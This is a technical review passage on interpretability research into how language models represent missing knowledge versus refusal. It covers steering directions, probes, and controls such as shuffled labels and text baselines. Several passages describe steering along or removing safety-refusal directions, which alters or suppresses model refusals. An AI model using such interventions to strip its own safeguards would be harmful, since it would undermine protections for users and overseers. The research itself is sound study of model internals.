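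Finally, the researcher should decide whether the context will include the model's own words when she records activations. If she records them after the model has written "I'm not sure", the direction may reflect those words. Recording before the reply avoids this, but the direction may still reflect words the model is about to write. If the target is a judgement about a particular answer, she can supply that answer in a fixed format without hedging. Earlier replies in a conversation cause the same problem, and Kamiński and colleagues ran a control without the model's replies.

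### Abstention directions for three causes

Itai and colleagues tested how much the construction of the pairs matters. They looked at three reasons for a model to abstain and built *slot-flipped* pairs for each, in which both prompts share a template:

- For ambiguity, they removed a detail or swapped in an ambiguous name. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" has one answer, but without "2006" it has several.
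- For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name with an invented one of the same type, as in the pair with *Pride and Prejudice* and Starlight Reverie.
- For human values, they replaced a harmful action and its object with harmless ones, so that a tutorial on picking a front-door lock became one on drafting a meal plan.

The language model Kimi-K3 wrote the pairs, starting from existing datasets. The researchers checked them with simple rules and then with Kimi-K3 itself, and 767 of the 1,000 missing-knowledge pairs passed. For comparison, they also assembled *source-independent* sets, in which the two classes do not share templates or topics. For missing knowledge, they took questions about fictional things from one dataset and real questions from another. They computed each direction as a difference in means from 64 pairs and scaled it to length one.

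They steered Qwen3-4B along each direction at every layer and tested it on 128 new pairs per cause. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. The main results use a push of 16 units, which had the largest effect without garbling much of the output. Adding a slot-flipped direction at some middle layers made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions, on questions about invented things, and on the answerable prompts for all three causes. The model already abstained on every harmful request, so adding the direction could not raise that rate. Subtracting the direction reduced abstention for all three causes. Source-independent directions had smaller effects throughout, and random directions had no clear effect.

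Steering along the missing-knowledge or human-values direction also changed abstention on prompts for the other two causes. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on questions about invented things but hardly changed it on harmful requests. In one example, the model was unsure who plays "Susie Trenton" in a film. After the researchers subtracted the *human-values* direction, it named an actress it had made up.

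Itai and colleagues conclude that the three directions share a component. At the layers where each direction worked best, the cosines were 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and human values, and 0.09 between ambiguity and human values. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real but small. Even at a cosine of 0.19, only about 4% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The cross-effects could come from this shared component, or from later layers that make the model decline in response to quite different signals.

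### Why stronger steering is not purer knowledge

The experiment counts abstentions, so the best-scoring direction is the one that produces the most of them. The result therefore doesn't show that the slot-flipped direction for missing knowledge is a cleaner measure of what the model knows. In the example with three properties, suppose the first is readiness to decline instead of epistemic state. A push of 16 along the contaminated direction moves the activation by about 4.3 in readiness to decline, and the same push along the cleaner direction moves it by about 14.3. Removing topic and phrasing would strengthen the steering effect even if the direction contained no information about knowledge.

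A shared template does not separate missing knowledge from readiness to decline, because the two still vary together in the slot-flipped pairs. The researchers also used slot-flipped pairs to evaluate both kinds of direction, which favours the slot-flipped directions. They acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of data and that it is still unclear what an abstention direction represents.

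The model's written reasoning also doesn't show whether the ambiguity direction changes its recognition of uncertainty or only pushes it towards abstaining. When Itai and colleagues added the direction, the model wrote that the question was ambiguous and asked which bill the user meant. They interpret this as a change in recognition. That may be right, but the written reasoning is also output, so a push towards abstaining could produce both the abstention and a stated reason for it.

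Many directions can steer the same behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven kinds of prompt to compute steering vectors for each of 36 behaviours. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall. The slot-flipped pairs still give better control of abstention from a small number of examples, and they rule out several explanations that a source-independent direction leaves open.

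### Familiar names and stored facts

A famous title and an invented one differ both in how familiar they are to the model and in the facts it has stored about them, even when the prompts are otherwise perfectly matched. Adding more pairs of this kind therefore can't separate the effects of familiarity from those of stored facts.

The known-name and unknown-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 may respond to something simpler than stored facts. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The unknown-name feature was active on the altered famous names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, unknown-name features were active more often and known-name features less often.

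Familiarity may help determine whether the model retrieves facts about a name. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attended less to it, even if the name was well known. Strengthening the known-name feature had the opposite effect. If the model does use familiarity this way, then familiarity is part of how it arrives at an answer, though still not the same as having the answer.

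Brzezinka had four models describe 42 famous athletes five times each, and counted an athlete as correctly described only if all five attempts were correct. By this strict standard, which also failed some answers for being cut short, the smallest model described none of the athletes correctly. Yet a probe on its activations separated them from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.99. The largest model described 19 of the 42 correctly, with about the same AUROC. Probes also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly, so odd spelling in the invented names is not the main explanation for the probes' success. Spelling may still contribute, since probes could tell obscure real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, although the models presumably knew almost nothing about either.

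His follow-up compared scores from similar probes with the number of Polish Wikipedia page views for each person or place. In models trained extensively on Polish text, the average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, it was 0.11 or less. Further training on Polish text raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in one model and from 0.10 to 0.28 in another, which fits the idea that the scores partly reflect exposure. In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a familiarity direction raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100% and cut refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero.

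Strong steering, however, may not show how a model normally behaves. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined the features from Gemma 2. Strong steering along the unknown-name feature raised abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%. But when they set the feature at the name's last token to a high value that occurs naturally, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error. Copying the feature's value from questions about unknown names into matched questions about known names reproduced about 12% of the usual difference in abstention. The feature separates known from unknown names and can force a refusal, but on this evidence it explains little of the model's ordinary abstention.

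Che and Li also varied familiarity without changing the facts by asking the same question about the same thing under two names, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common names. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying just the known-name feature recovered none. The model had stored many of these facts but could not retrieve them as easily from the rare name. A researcher therefore has to decide whether "the model knows this" means that the fact is stored somewhere or that the model can retrieve it from this particular prompt.

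### Pairs that separate the two

The opposite kind of pair uses a familiar name and a missing fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that the gap between recognising a name and knowing when the thing was founded or opened widens as the thing becomes more prominent. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about years and to under 1% of questions about capitals. Pairs can also use fiction. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares statements about well-known fictional things, which models have probably seen in training, with statements about invented ones. Neither kind is true or false of the real world, so familiarity can vary without real-world truth varying too.

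The table shows what each kind of pair can do. No kind isolates knowledge perfectly, but their weaknesses differ, so a direction that gives consistent results across several kinds is more convincing than one that works on a single kind.

| Pair | What differs | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An invented novel and a famous one | Familiarity and stored facts | Odd spelling |
| An obscure real novel and a famous one | Familiarity and stored facts | Neither can be ruled out |
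| A rare and a common name for the same game | Familiarity | The rare name may make the facts harder to retrieve |
| A famous bridge's opening year (not stored) and its city (stored) | Stored facts | The two questions ask for different things |
| The opening years of two equally famous bridges, only one of them stored | Stored facts | Lucky guesses, and too few examples |

The last row comes closest to isolating knowledge, but it also makes the signal much harder to find. It requires checking each fact on the model being studied, ideally over many samples, because the same bridge may belong to different classes for different models. When Brzezinka compared the famous athletes his models described correctly with those they got wrong, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. In three of the eight comparisons with enough examples, the probe did no better than one trained on shuffled labels.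 With only 42 athletes, this doesn't show that the information is absent, but the probes clearly did not match their near-perfect scores on invented names.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for such a signal by leaving out refusals and comparing activations just before correct and incorrect answers. The best feature they found in the chat version of Gemma 2B separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature was most active in passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It might track the model's own uncertainty or the general idea of something unknown.

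Labelling pairs by correctness may also limit what they can reveal. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. Wrong answers built on strong but misleading associations had activations that largely overlapped with those for correct answers. If the model links one bridge to the wrong year as firmly as it links another to the right one, a pair labelled by correctness may differ very little inside the model. A researcher who wants to know how well the model's answer is supported, not whether it is right, needs to contrast stronger and weaker evidence within the same question.

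The choice of question also affects how often a model declines when it doesn't know the answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four chat models about invented subjects across 15 relations. For some relations the models tended to decline, and for others they tended to make up an answer. They made up answers more often when a linear formula could approximate the step from the subject's representation to the answer's (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). A researcher can therefore choose question templates for which the model makes up an answer about as often as it declines, so that the label "unknown" no longer predicts whether it declines. Researchers can also build this separation into the design by using matched sets of four prompts that vary missing knowledge and refusal independently.

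## Telling lack of knowledge from refusal

A chatbot may say it can't help when a user asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, because the number doesn't exist. It may say much the same when the user asks for a neighbour's number, because that number is private. A researcher who labels both replies "uncertain" will get a direction that responds to privacy rules as well as to missing knowledge.

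Refusals also miss much of what a model doesn't know. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google. The model answered 27% correctly, refused 31% and got 42% wrong. Labelling questions by whether the model refused them would put the wrong answers in the same class as the correct ones. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to decline questions it couldn't answer, it refused 63% and answered 18% correctly, so it was presumably declining some that it could have answered before. The original model also refused 26% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

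### Sets of four matched prompts

Son and colleagues wanted to know whether the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism, so they compared them on prompts that were as similar as possible. They built 213 sets of four. In one of their examples, every prompt begins "How can I find the phone number for" and only the ending changes:

| Reason for refusing | Ending that the model should refuse | Ending that it should answer |
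|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | the character Zane Carter from the novel *The Lost City* | the Library of Congress |
| Safety | Sarah Johnson, who lives in my apartment building | my apartment building's management office |

The sets cover 20 topics, including private records, fraud and medical advice. A language model wrote 600 pairs of prompts that models should refuse. Of these pairs, 384 passed automatic checks, and the language model then wrote an answerable counterpart for each prompt. The researchers kept only the sets on which all six models they tested refused both prompts in the middle column and answered both in the right-hand column. The six were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a copy of each that the researchers had fine-tuned to decline, first when it lacked knowledge and then for safety reasons.

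They averaged the difference between the refused and answered prompts in each row, measured at the last token of the prompt. This gave a knowledge-refusal direction and a safety-refusal direction at every layer.

Shared wording alone could make the refused prompts look alike inside the model. To check this, Son and colleagues compared raw activations. In Llama, the average cosine similarity was 0.90 between the two refused prompts and 0.94 between the two answered prompts. The answered prompts were the more similar pair at every layer of all six models. The researchers conclude that shared templates do not explain the similarity of the refusals, but the result doesn't support this, because the answered prompts would also be at least as similar as the refused ones if templates explained everything. The subtraction is better protection because it cancels out any wording that a refused prompt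 shares with its answered counterpart.

The subtraction can't remove any other change that both rows share. In the phone example, both rows go from a named person to an institution, so both directions include that change, which will make them look more alike. The two reasons for refusing also overlap. The model presumably has no phone number for Sarah Johnson either, and a request for Zane Carter's still looks like a request for someone's personal details.

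### How much the two directions share

The cosine between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, between a quarter and halfway through the layers. For two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, it was 0.78 and 0.72. On a second set of 125 matched examples, it was 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B.

Son and colleagues then split each direction into a common part and a specific part. Let **k** and **s** be the knowledge and safety directions, scaled to length one, and let *c* be their cosine. The common direction **b** lies halfway between them:

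$$\mathbf{b} = \frac{\mathbf{k}+\mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{k}+\mathbf{s}\|}, \qquad \|\mathbf{k}+\mathbf{s}\|^2 = 2 + 2c$$

The length of **k** along **b** is therefore

$$\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{b} = \frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

and the part left over has length $\sqrt{(1-c)/2}$. Cosines of 0.70 and 0.79 give 0.92 and 0.95 for the common part and 0.39 and 0.32 for the rest, which are exactly the ranges in the paper. The 0.92–0.95 is just the cosine in another form, so it adds no evidence of a shared direction. It also sounds more impressive than it is, because two directions at right angles would score 0.71.

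A probe that separated all refused prompts from all answered ones beat a version trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUROC. A probe that separated the two kinds of refusal beat its shuffled version by only 0.11. Refusal is therefore much easier to detect from the activations than the reason for it, partly because the researchers wrote the two refused prompts to be as similar as possible.

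The bigger limitation is that the final filter kept only sets in which every prompt about something nonexistent led to a refusal and every answerable one led to an answer. Missing knowledge and refusal therefore coincide in all 213 sets, so the "knowledge" direction could reflect either.

### Transfer from safety to knowledge, and back

If the two refusals work the same way, a probe trained on one should also detect the other. Probes trained on the safety prompts classified the knowledge prompts with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86, but probes trained on the knowledge prompts reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on the safety prompts, where chance is 0.5. The same asymmetry appeared in both newer models and when the researchers reversed the order of fine-tuning. They take this to mean that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals depend more on something specific to them.

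The difficulty of the prompts explains part of the asymmetry, but the cosine can't explain any of it because it is the same in both directions. Probes trained and tested on knowledge prompts scored about 0.95, while those trained and tested on safety prompts scored 0.82 to 0.86. In four of the six models, the safety-trained probe even did slightly better on knowledge prompts than on safety prompts. Comparing each transfer score with the score of a probe trained on the same kind of prompt as the test reduces the asymmetry from 0.22–0.27 to 0.08–0.17.

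The rest could come from the position of the probe's boundary. Suppose a probe trained on knowledge prompts scores refused ones at 3 and answered ones at −3, so that the boundary is at 0. On the safety prompts, refused ones might score 6 and answered ones 2. The probe would rank these perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it would classify all of them as refusals and be right half the time. Son and colleagues report accuracy here, and AUROC would show whether the direction fails to transfer or only the boundary does.

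### Where the reasons separate

Son and colleagues also looked for the layer at which the model begins to distinguish the two reasons. They removed the common part from the knowledge direction at the final layer, then projected the two average differences at each earlier layer onto what remained. Both projections stayed near zero through most of the network and separated in the last few layers, where knowledge became positive and safety negative.

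The opposite signs at the final layer also follow from arithmetic, because removing **b** from **k** and from **s** always leaves exact negatives of each other. The late timing is more informative, and it persisted when the researchers used leftover directions from other layers. But they did not rescale the differences, and activations usually grow from layer to layer, which would exaggerate a late rise.

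Son and colleagues interpreted these directions with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output weights to a direction to see which tokens it makes more likely. In the fine-tuned Llama, the common direction favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words linked to knowledge, such as "presently", from words linked to safety, such as "illegal" and "privacy". They describe the process as "commit-then-specify", in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds.

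That is plausible, but the leftover knowledge component may represent the model's excuse rather than its lack of knowledge, especially in the last layers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) traces the signal from a probe for knowledge-based abstention in Qwen3-1.7B to the stock opening "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

### Other studies find much less overlap

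Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine between a safety-refusal direction and an epistemic-abstention direction averaged 0.05 across layers and never exceeded 0.18. The cosine was −0.04 in Qwen3-8B and 0.12 in Gemma 2 9B. To test the overlap another way, Aaliyan removed the safety direction from Llama's activations. Safety refusals changed a great deal, but the rate of epistemic abstention went from 0.82 to 0.88, a difference within sampling error.

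Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for eleven kinds of request that models decline, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and the directions fell into a safety group and a group for unclear or impossible requests. None of the eleven kinds covers only requests where the model lacks factual knowledge.

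These moderate cosines could arise even if the refusals share nothing, because Joad and colleagues subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts for most categories. Suppose the averages for two categories and for the harmless pool are all equally far apart. The three averages then form an equilateral triangle. Both directions start from the harmless corner, so they meet at 60° and have a cosine of 0.5.

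Steering Gemma along any of the eleven directions at full strength made it refuse nearly every prompt, including harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. But when the model refuses nearly everything, the directions' effects can't differ much. At 30% of that strength, the model refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction.

The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the model gave. Researchers steered a model along the direction for questions that treat it as a person and asked it how to steal money from an old lady. It replied that, as an AI, it was not capable of stealing. The real objection is that the request is harmful, so a model's stated reason for refusing is also an unreliable label for the actual reason.

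All three studies tested Gemma 2 9B and found cosines of 0.71, 0.12 and mostly 0.4 to 0.6, so the model can't be the main source of the disagreement. The choice of layer can't explain it either, since Aaliyan's highest value in any layer of Llama is far below the peak that Son and colleagues found in a closely related model. That leaves mostly the choice of prompts and what the researchers subtract.

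*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) shows how much the subtraction can matter. Du and Hu studied questions that have no valid answer, such as the value of cot(−540°), in 11 models. They computed one direction for impossible against answerable questions and another for harmful against harmless requests. The cosine between the two averaged 0.24 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.78 across models and subjects. The average fell to about 0.10 after they removed the 100 directions along which answerable prompts varied most, which they interpret as mainly topic, format and syntax.

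| Study | What the two directions contrast | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Refused and answered prompts, with one topic and format for both reasons | 0.70 to 0.79 at the peak layer |
| Joad and colleagues | Two kinds of declined request, mostly against one harmless pool | Typically 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Du and Hu | Impossible and answerable questions; harmful and harmless requests | 0.24, or 0.10 after the removal |
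| Itai and colleagues | Invented and real names; harmful and harmless tasks, with separate templates | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Contrast pairs for epistemic abstention; contrast pairs for safety refusal | 0.05 on average |

The cosines compare different pairs of directions, so they don't contradict one another. The high values come from the design in which the two directions have the most in common besides refusal. Matching within each pair isn't enough, since Itai and colleagues also did this and didn't get high values.

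The effects on behaviour are harder to reconcile. Itai and colleagues reduced abstention on questions about invented things by steering along the human-values direction, while Aaliyan removed a similar direction and saw no reduction. They used different models and intervention sizes, which could explain the different results. Computing both sets of directions on one model would help settle the question. For now, a small shared component seems likely, but a cosine of 0.7 or more seems specific to one family of prompts.

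### Separating not knowing from declining

A researcher who wants a direction for missing knowledge needs prompts on which the model declines although it knows the answer, and others on which it answers although it doesn't:

| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the author | Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | The same question, with an instruction not to name authors |
| It doesn't know the author | An obscure novel, for which it makes up an author | An obscure novel, for which it says it doesn't know |

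Safety refusals are not a sufficient control on their own. Suppose that missing knowledge, declining and harmful content each add one unit to the activation, along perpendicular directions **u**, **v** and **h**. The knowledge-refusal direction is then **u** + **v**, and the safety-refusal direction is **v** + **h**. Removing the common direction, as Son and colleagues define it, leaves a remainder along **u** − **h**. Scores along this remainder no longer depend on whether the model declines, but they are lower for harmful requests than for harmless ones, even if the model knows the answers to both.

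There is some evidence that **h** is large. Joad and colleagues computed a direction by contrasting harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. This direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with their usual direction, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. If the usual direction mostly represented declining, the two should be much more similar.

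The instruction not to name authors avoids this problem, because the prompt is harmless and the model knows the answer. Subtracting the activations for the same question with an instruction that permits the answer leaves roughly **v**. The researcher can then scale **v** to length one and remove it from her knowledge-refusal direction **d**:

$$\mathbf{d}' = \mathbf{d} - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{v}})\,\hat{\mathbf{v}}$$

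In the example, this turns **u** + **v** into **u**. Safety refusals are then a good test. If the model knows the answers to both a refused request and an answered one, **d**′ should score the refused request no higher. If **d**′ still scores it higher, refusal probably occupies more than one direction and she has removed only part of it.

Removal can also take away too much, because not knowing and declining may overlap in a real model, for instance if one often leads to the other. A weak remainder would then not show that the model lacks a representation of missing knowledge. If the model guesses on enough questions, it is safer to skip the removal and contrast the two cells in the "Model answers" column directly.

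The decisive test is to drop every prompt the model refuses, measure its accuracy on the rest over repeated samples, and check whether the direction gives higher scores to the questions the model usually gets wrong. A direction that only tracks refusal should separate these questions much less well, although it may still pick up how close the model came to refusing.

In a similar test, Du and Hu's direction for impossible questions separated them from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.94. In samples of 50 impossible questions for each of four models and both subjects, the models never plainly refused. They sometimes pointed out the problem but often just answered, so it is unlikely that the direction merely reflects a refusal the model is about to write.

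However, a question nobody can answer differs from one whose answer the model doesn't know, and a direction that detects one may not detect the other. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on five models using SelfAware, the benchmark that mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones. Wagner divided the questions into those the model answered correctly, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. A probe for answerability separated the last group from the others with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But in Gemma 2 2B, the probe's average score barely differed between questions the model got right (0.90) and answerable ones it got wrong (0.86), compared with −0.90 for unanswerable questions.

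Wagner trained the probe to put correct and wrong answers in the same class, which could have caused its direction to place them close together. When he left the wrong answers out of training, the new direction still placed them close to the correct ones and separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70.

The activations did contain information about ordinary mistakes. Probes trained to predict correctness reached 0.80 to 0.88 in the three larger models, but only 0.59 and 0.64 in the two smaller ones. Wagner counted an answer as correct if it matched the answer key, so refusals presumably counted as mistakes, and the probes may partly predict refusals. Repeating the comparison without refusals would show how much of the signal reflects lack of knowledge.

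## Comparing the probe with chance and with simple text features

Wagner's larger models had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88 for predicting correctness. To judge these scores, we need to know what a researcher could achieve without measuring the model's epistemic state. Someone who has never used a language model would guess that it is more likely to know the capital of France than the winner of a minor literary prize in 1971. A probe that picks up the same cues from the question will score well above 0.5, so beating chance is not enough to show that a probe measures the model's epistemic state.

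### Checks against chance

Suppose the researcher samples four answers to each question and splits all the answers at random into training and test sets. Most test questions will then also appear in training, so the probe can memorise which questions the model usually gets right. Keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split prevents this. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that a random split of related examples had inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model. Kirin also computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because four answers to one question carry less information than answers to four different questions.

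She can then shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer. This shows how well a probe scores when the labels carry no information, and that score can differ from chance. In one of Kirin's experiments, a probe had to pick the best of several candidate answers, where random picks would succeed 28% of the time. Probes with shuffled labels succeeded 33–42% of the time, for reasons Kirin could not identify. One probe with the real labels succeeded 40% of the time, which is 12 percentage points above chance but only 6 above its own shuffled version.

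Steering experiments also need a comparison with random directions of equal length, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei pushed Gemma 2 2B's activations along a refusal direction by about 0.3 times their typical length. This turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–7% for two random directions. With a push three times as large, the refusal direction reached 40% and the random ones up to 20%, so some of the effect of strong steering may come from its size alone.

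Random directions are easy to beat because they are nearly at right angles to almost everything the model computes. Even a direction for topic would beat them. A direction fitted to shuffled labels is a stricter comparison because it follows the ways in which real activations vary. Kirin measured how much of a direction for correct answers lay within the space that a set of perturbations could reach, and found 1.8% of its squared length. That is slightly more than the 1.4% or so expected for a random direction, but less than the 2.3% average for directions fitted to shuffled labels.

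A flexible probe can also do well by memorising particular words. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure this. They gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can learn them only by recognising the words and memorising which label goes with which. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

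$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

For questions about novels, the researcher could flip a coin for each author and assign the result to every question about that author. If a nonlinear network predicts correctness with 90% accuracy and the coin flips with 84%, its selectivity is 6 points. A linear probe that scores 86% and 56% has a selectivity of 30 points. The network may largely have memorised which authors the model knows well, so the linear probe is better evidence despite its lower accuracy. This control works only if the same authors appear in the training and test data. If she splits the data by author, no probe can predict the coin flips for new authors better than chance, and selectivity is the accuracy minus 50 points.

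A probe that detects only the length of the question could pass all these checks, because length may well predict the real labels on new questions and will not predict shuffled labels or coin flips.

### What the text alone can predict

To deal with this, the researcher can train a second classifier on the text alone and count only the probe's advantage over it. Kazei did this with ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema. The questions fall into three categories, which are well-known facts, obscure facts, and events from after the models' training data ended. One of his four text baselines uses weighted word counts, and another uses simple features such as the question's length and any year it mentions. The third adds the question's subject to those features, and the fourth also adds its category. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

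| What the classifier predicts | Always guessing the more common label | Best text baseline | Probe at its best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Correctness, without recent events | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Correctness, obscure facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% |

When questions about recent events are excluded, the probe beats the simplest guess by 32.1 points but the best text baseline by only 3.0. On obscure facts, the text baseline does better than the probe. The small positive margins may overstate the probe's advantage, because Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the probe but the best of only four baselines. Many questions also share templates, and he did not keep those questions together when splitting the data, though this probably helps the text baselines as much as the probe.

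The activations add more, 7.4 points, when the task is to predict whether the model will refuse or give a wrong answer. Kazei points out that refusing is the model's own decision, so something in its activations has to encode it. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent that. A probe meant to find an epistemic state may therefore find its expression more easily.

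Results for other models were quite different. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, two trivia benchmarks, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best text baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points. This model often refuses to answer, and refusals counted as incorrect, but the probe still led by 20.8 and 17.7 points when they were excluded. With refusals included, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B led by 4.4 and 9.6 points. Model size is not the main reason for the difference, since the probe's advantage for the larger Qwen3-4B was only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama's training that teaches it to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong.

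However, part of Llama's 20-point margin could reflect how famous the names in the questions are rather than self-knowledge. A language model's activations probably indicate how famous a name is, but word counts can't do so if the name never appears in the training questions. Any language model might pick up this information from the same question.

If the researcher records activations after the model has answered, features of the answer's text can also help predict whether it is wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested length alone as a predictor, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question-answering benchmarks. For Llama, the length of a single answer gave an average AUROC of 0.671 for detecting wrong answers, and the spread of lengths across ten sampled answers gave 0.751. EigenScore, a detector that compares activations across samples, reached 0.747, and the best detector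 reached 0.784. For Mistral, average length (0.713) also scored higher than EigenScore (0.694). EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral, so it may mostly measure length. None of these detectors is a trained probe, but a probe could easily learn to rely on length if the wrong answers in its training data are longer.

Answer length can also bias the labels. Many researchers graded answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and counted scores below 0.3 as wrong. In the data examined in *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below this threshold, whether or not they were right. When a language model graded the answers instead, one detector's AUROC for Mistral fell from 0.852 to 0.584. A probe trained on ROUGE labels could score well by learning ROUGE's bias against long answers.

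A signal that correlates with answer length can still be valid, because wrong answers may be both longer and less certain. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) measured how concentrated a model's probabilities are at the first meaningful token of its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, the correlation between this measure and answer length weakened from −0.16 to −0.02 when they controlled for correctness. On TriviaQA it weakened only from −0.23 to −0.18, so some dependence on length remained.

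The measure needs one answer and no training, and it predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.820 across three models and two benchmarks. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 on the same questions might therefore add nothing to the model's output probabilities. This matters if the researcher claims to have found information missing from the outputs, but much less if her target is answer evidence, which these probabilities help to measure.

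### Comparing answers to the same question

A text baseline controls only for the features it includes. Gekhman and colleagues instead compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which controls for everything about the question.

The difference can be large. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right, while the other half are hard, and it gets 10% right. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy will give a right answer the higher score if the right answer comes from an easy question and the wrong one from a hard question. If both come from the same kind of question they tie, and a tie counts as half:

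$$\text{AUROC} = 0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

Within a single question every pair is a tie, so the same probe scores exactly 0.5.

Kirin ran both kinds of comparison on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The model solved small logic puzzles, using a few facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. An earlier version of the test used activations from just before the line with the final answer, but 56% of the answers already contained the correct conclusion by then, so the probe might only have been checking a finished answer. In the new version, Kirin averaged the activations over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and kept only answers that did not yet contain a conclusion.

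On the first set of puzzles, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.758 whether the eventual answer would be right, while the probabilities of the tokens written so far gave 0.515. Kirin then built a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the token-probability baseline, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it needs. This baseline reached 0.681, the activations alone 0.683, and the two together 0.734. Adding the activations to the baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

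Baseline features can get lost when they are combined with activations. Kirin at first compressed the 24,576 activation values and the handful of baseline features in one step. The baseline features kept about 0.01% of the weight, so the combined probe behaved as if they were missing. Compressing only the activations and adding the baseline features afterwards fixed this.

In 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (AUROC 0.740, interval 0.636 to 0.831), compared with 52% for the baseline. Puzzle difficulty cannot explain the probe's result, because both answers in a pair are to the same puzzle. The baseline was bound to do poorly on this test, because its six facts about the puzzle are identical for both answers and only the token probabilities can differ.

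The probe's signal may not be private information either. A classifier that used only word counts from the same text picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. In 78% of all 237 pairs, including those from the training questions, the wrong answer stated its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in 52% of the others. It may therefore be detecting that the model is about to jump to a conclusion, which often leads to a wrong answer and is already visible in the wording. Kirin's within-question results for grade-school mathematics (53%) and for a second version of the model (57%) could both be due to chance.

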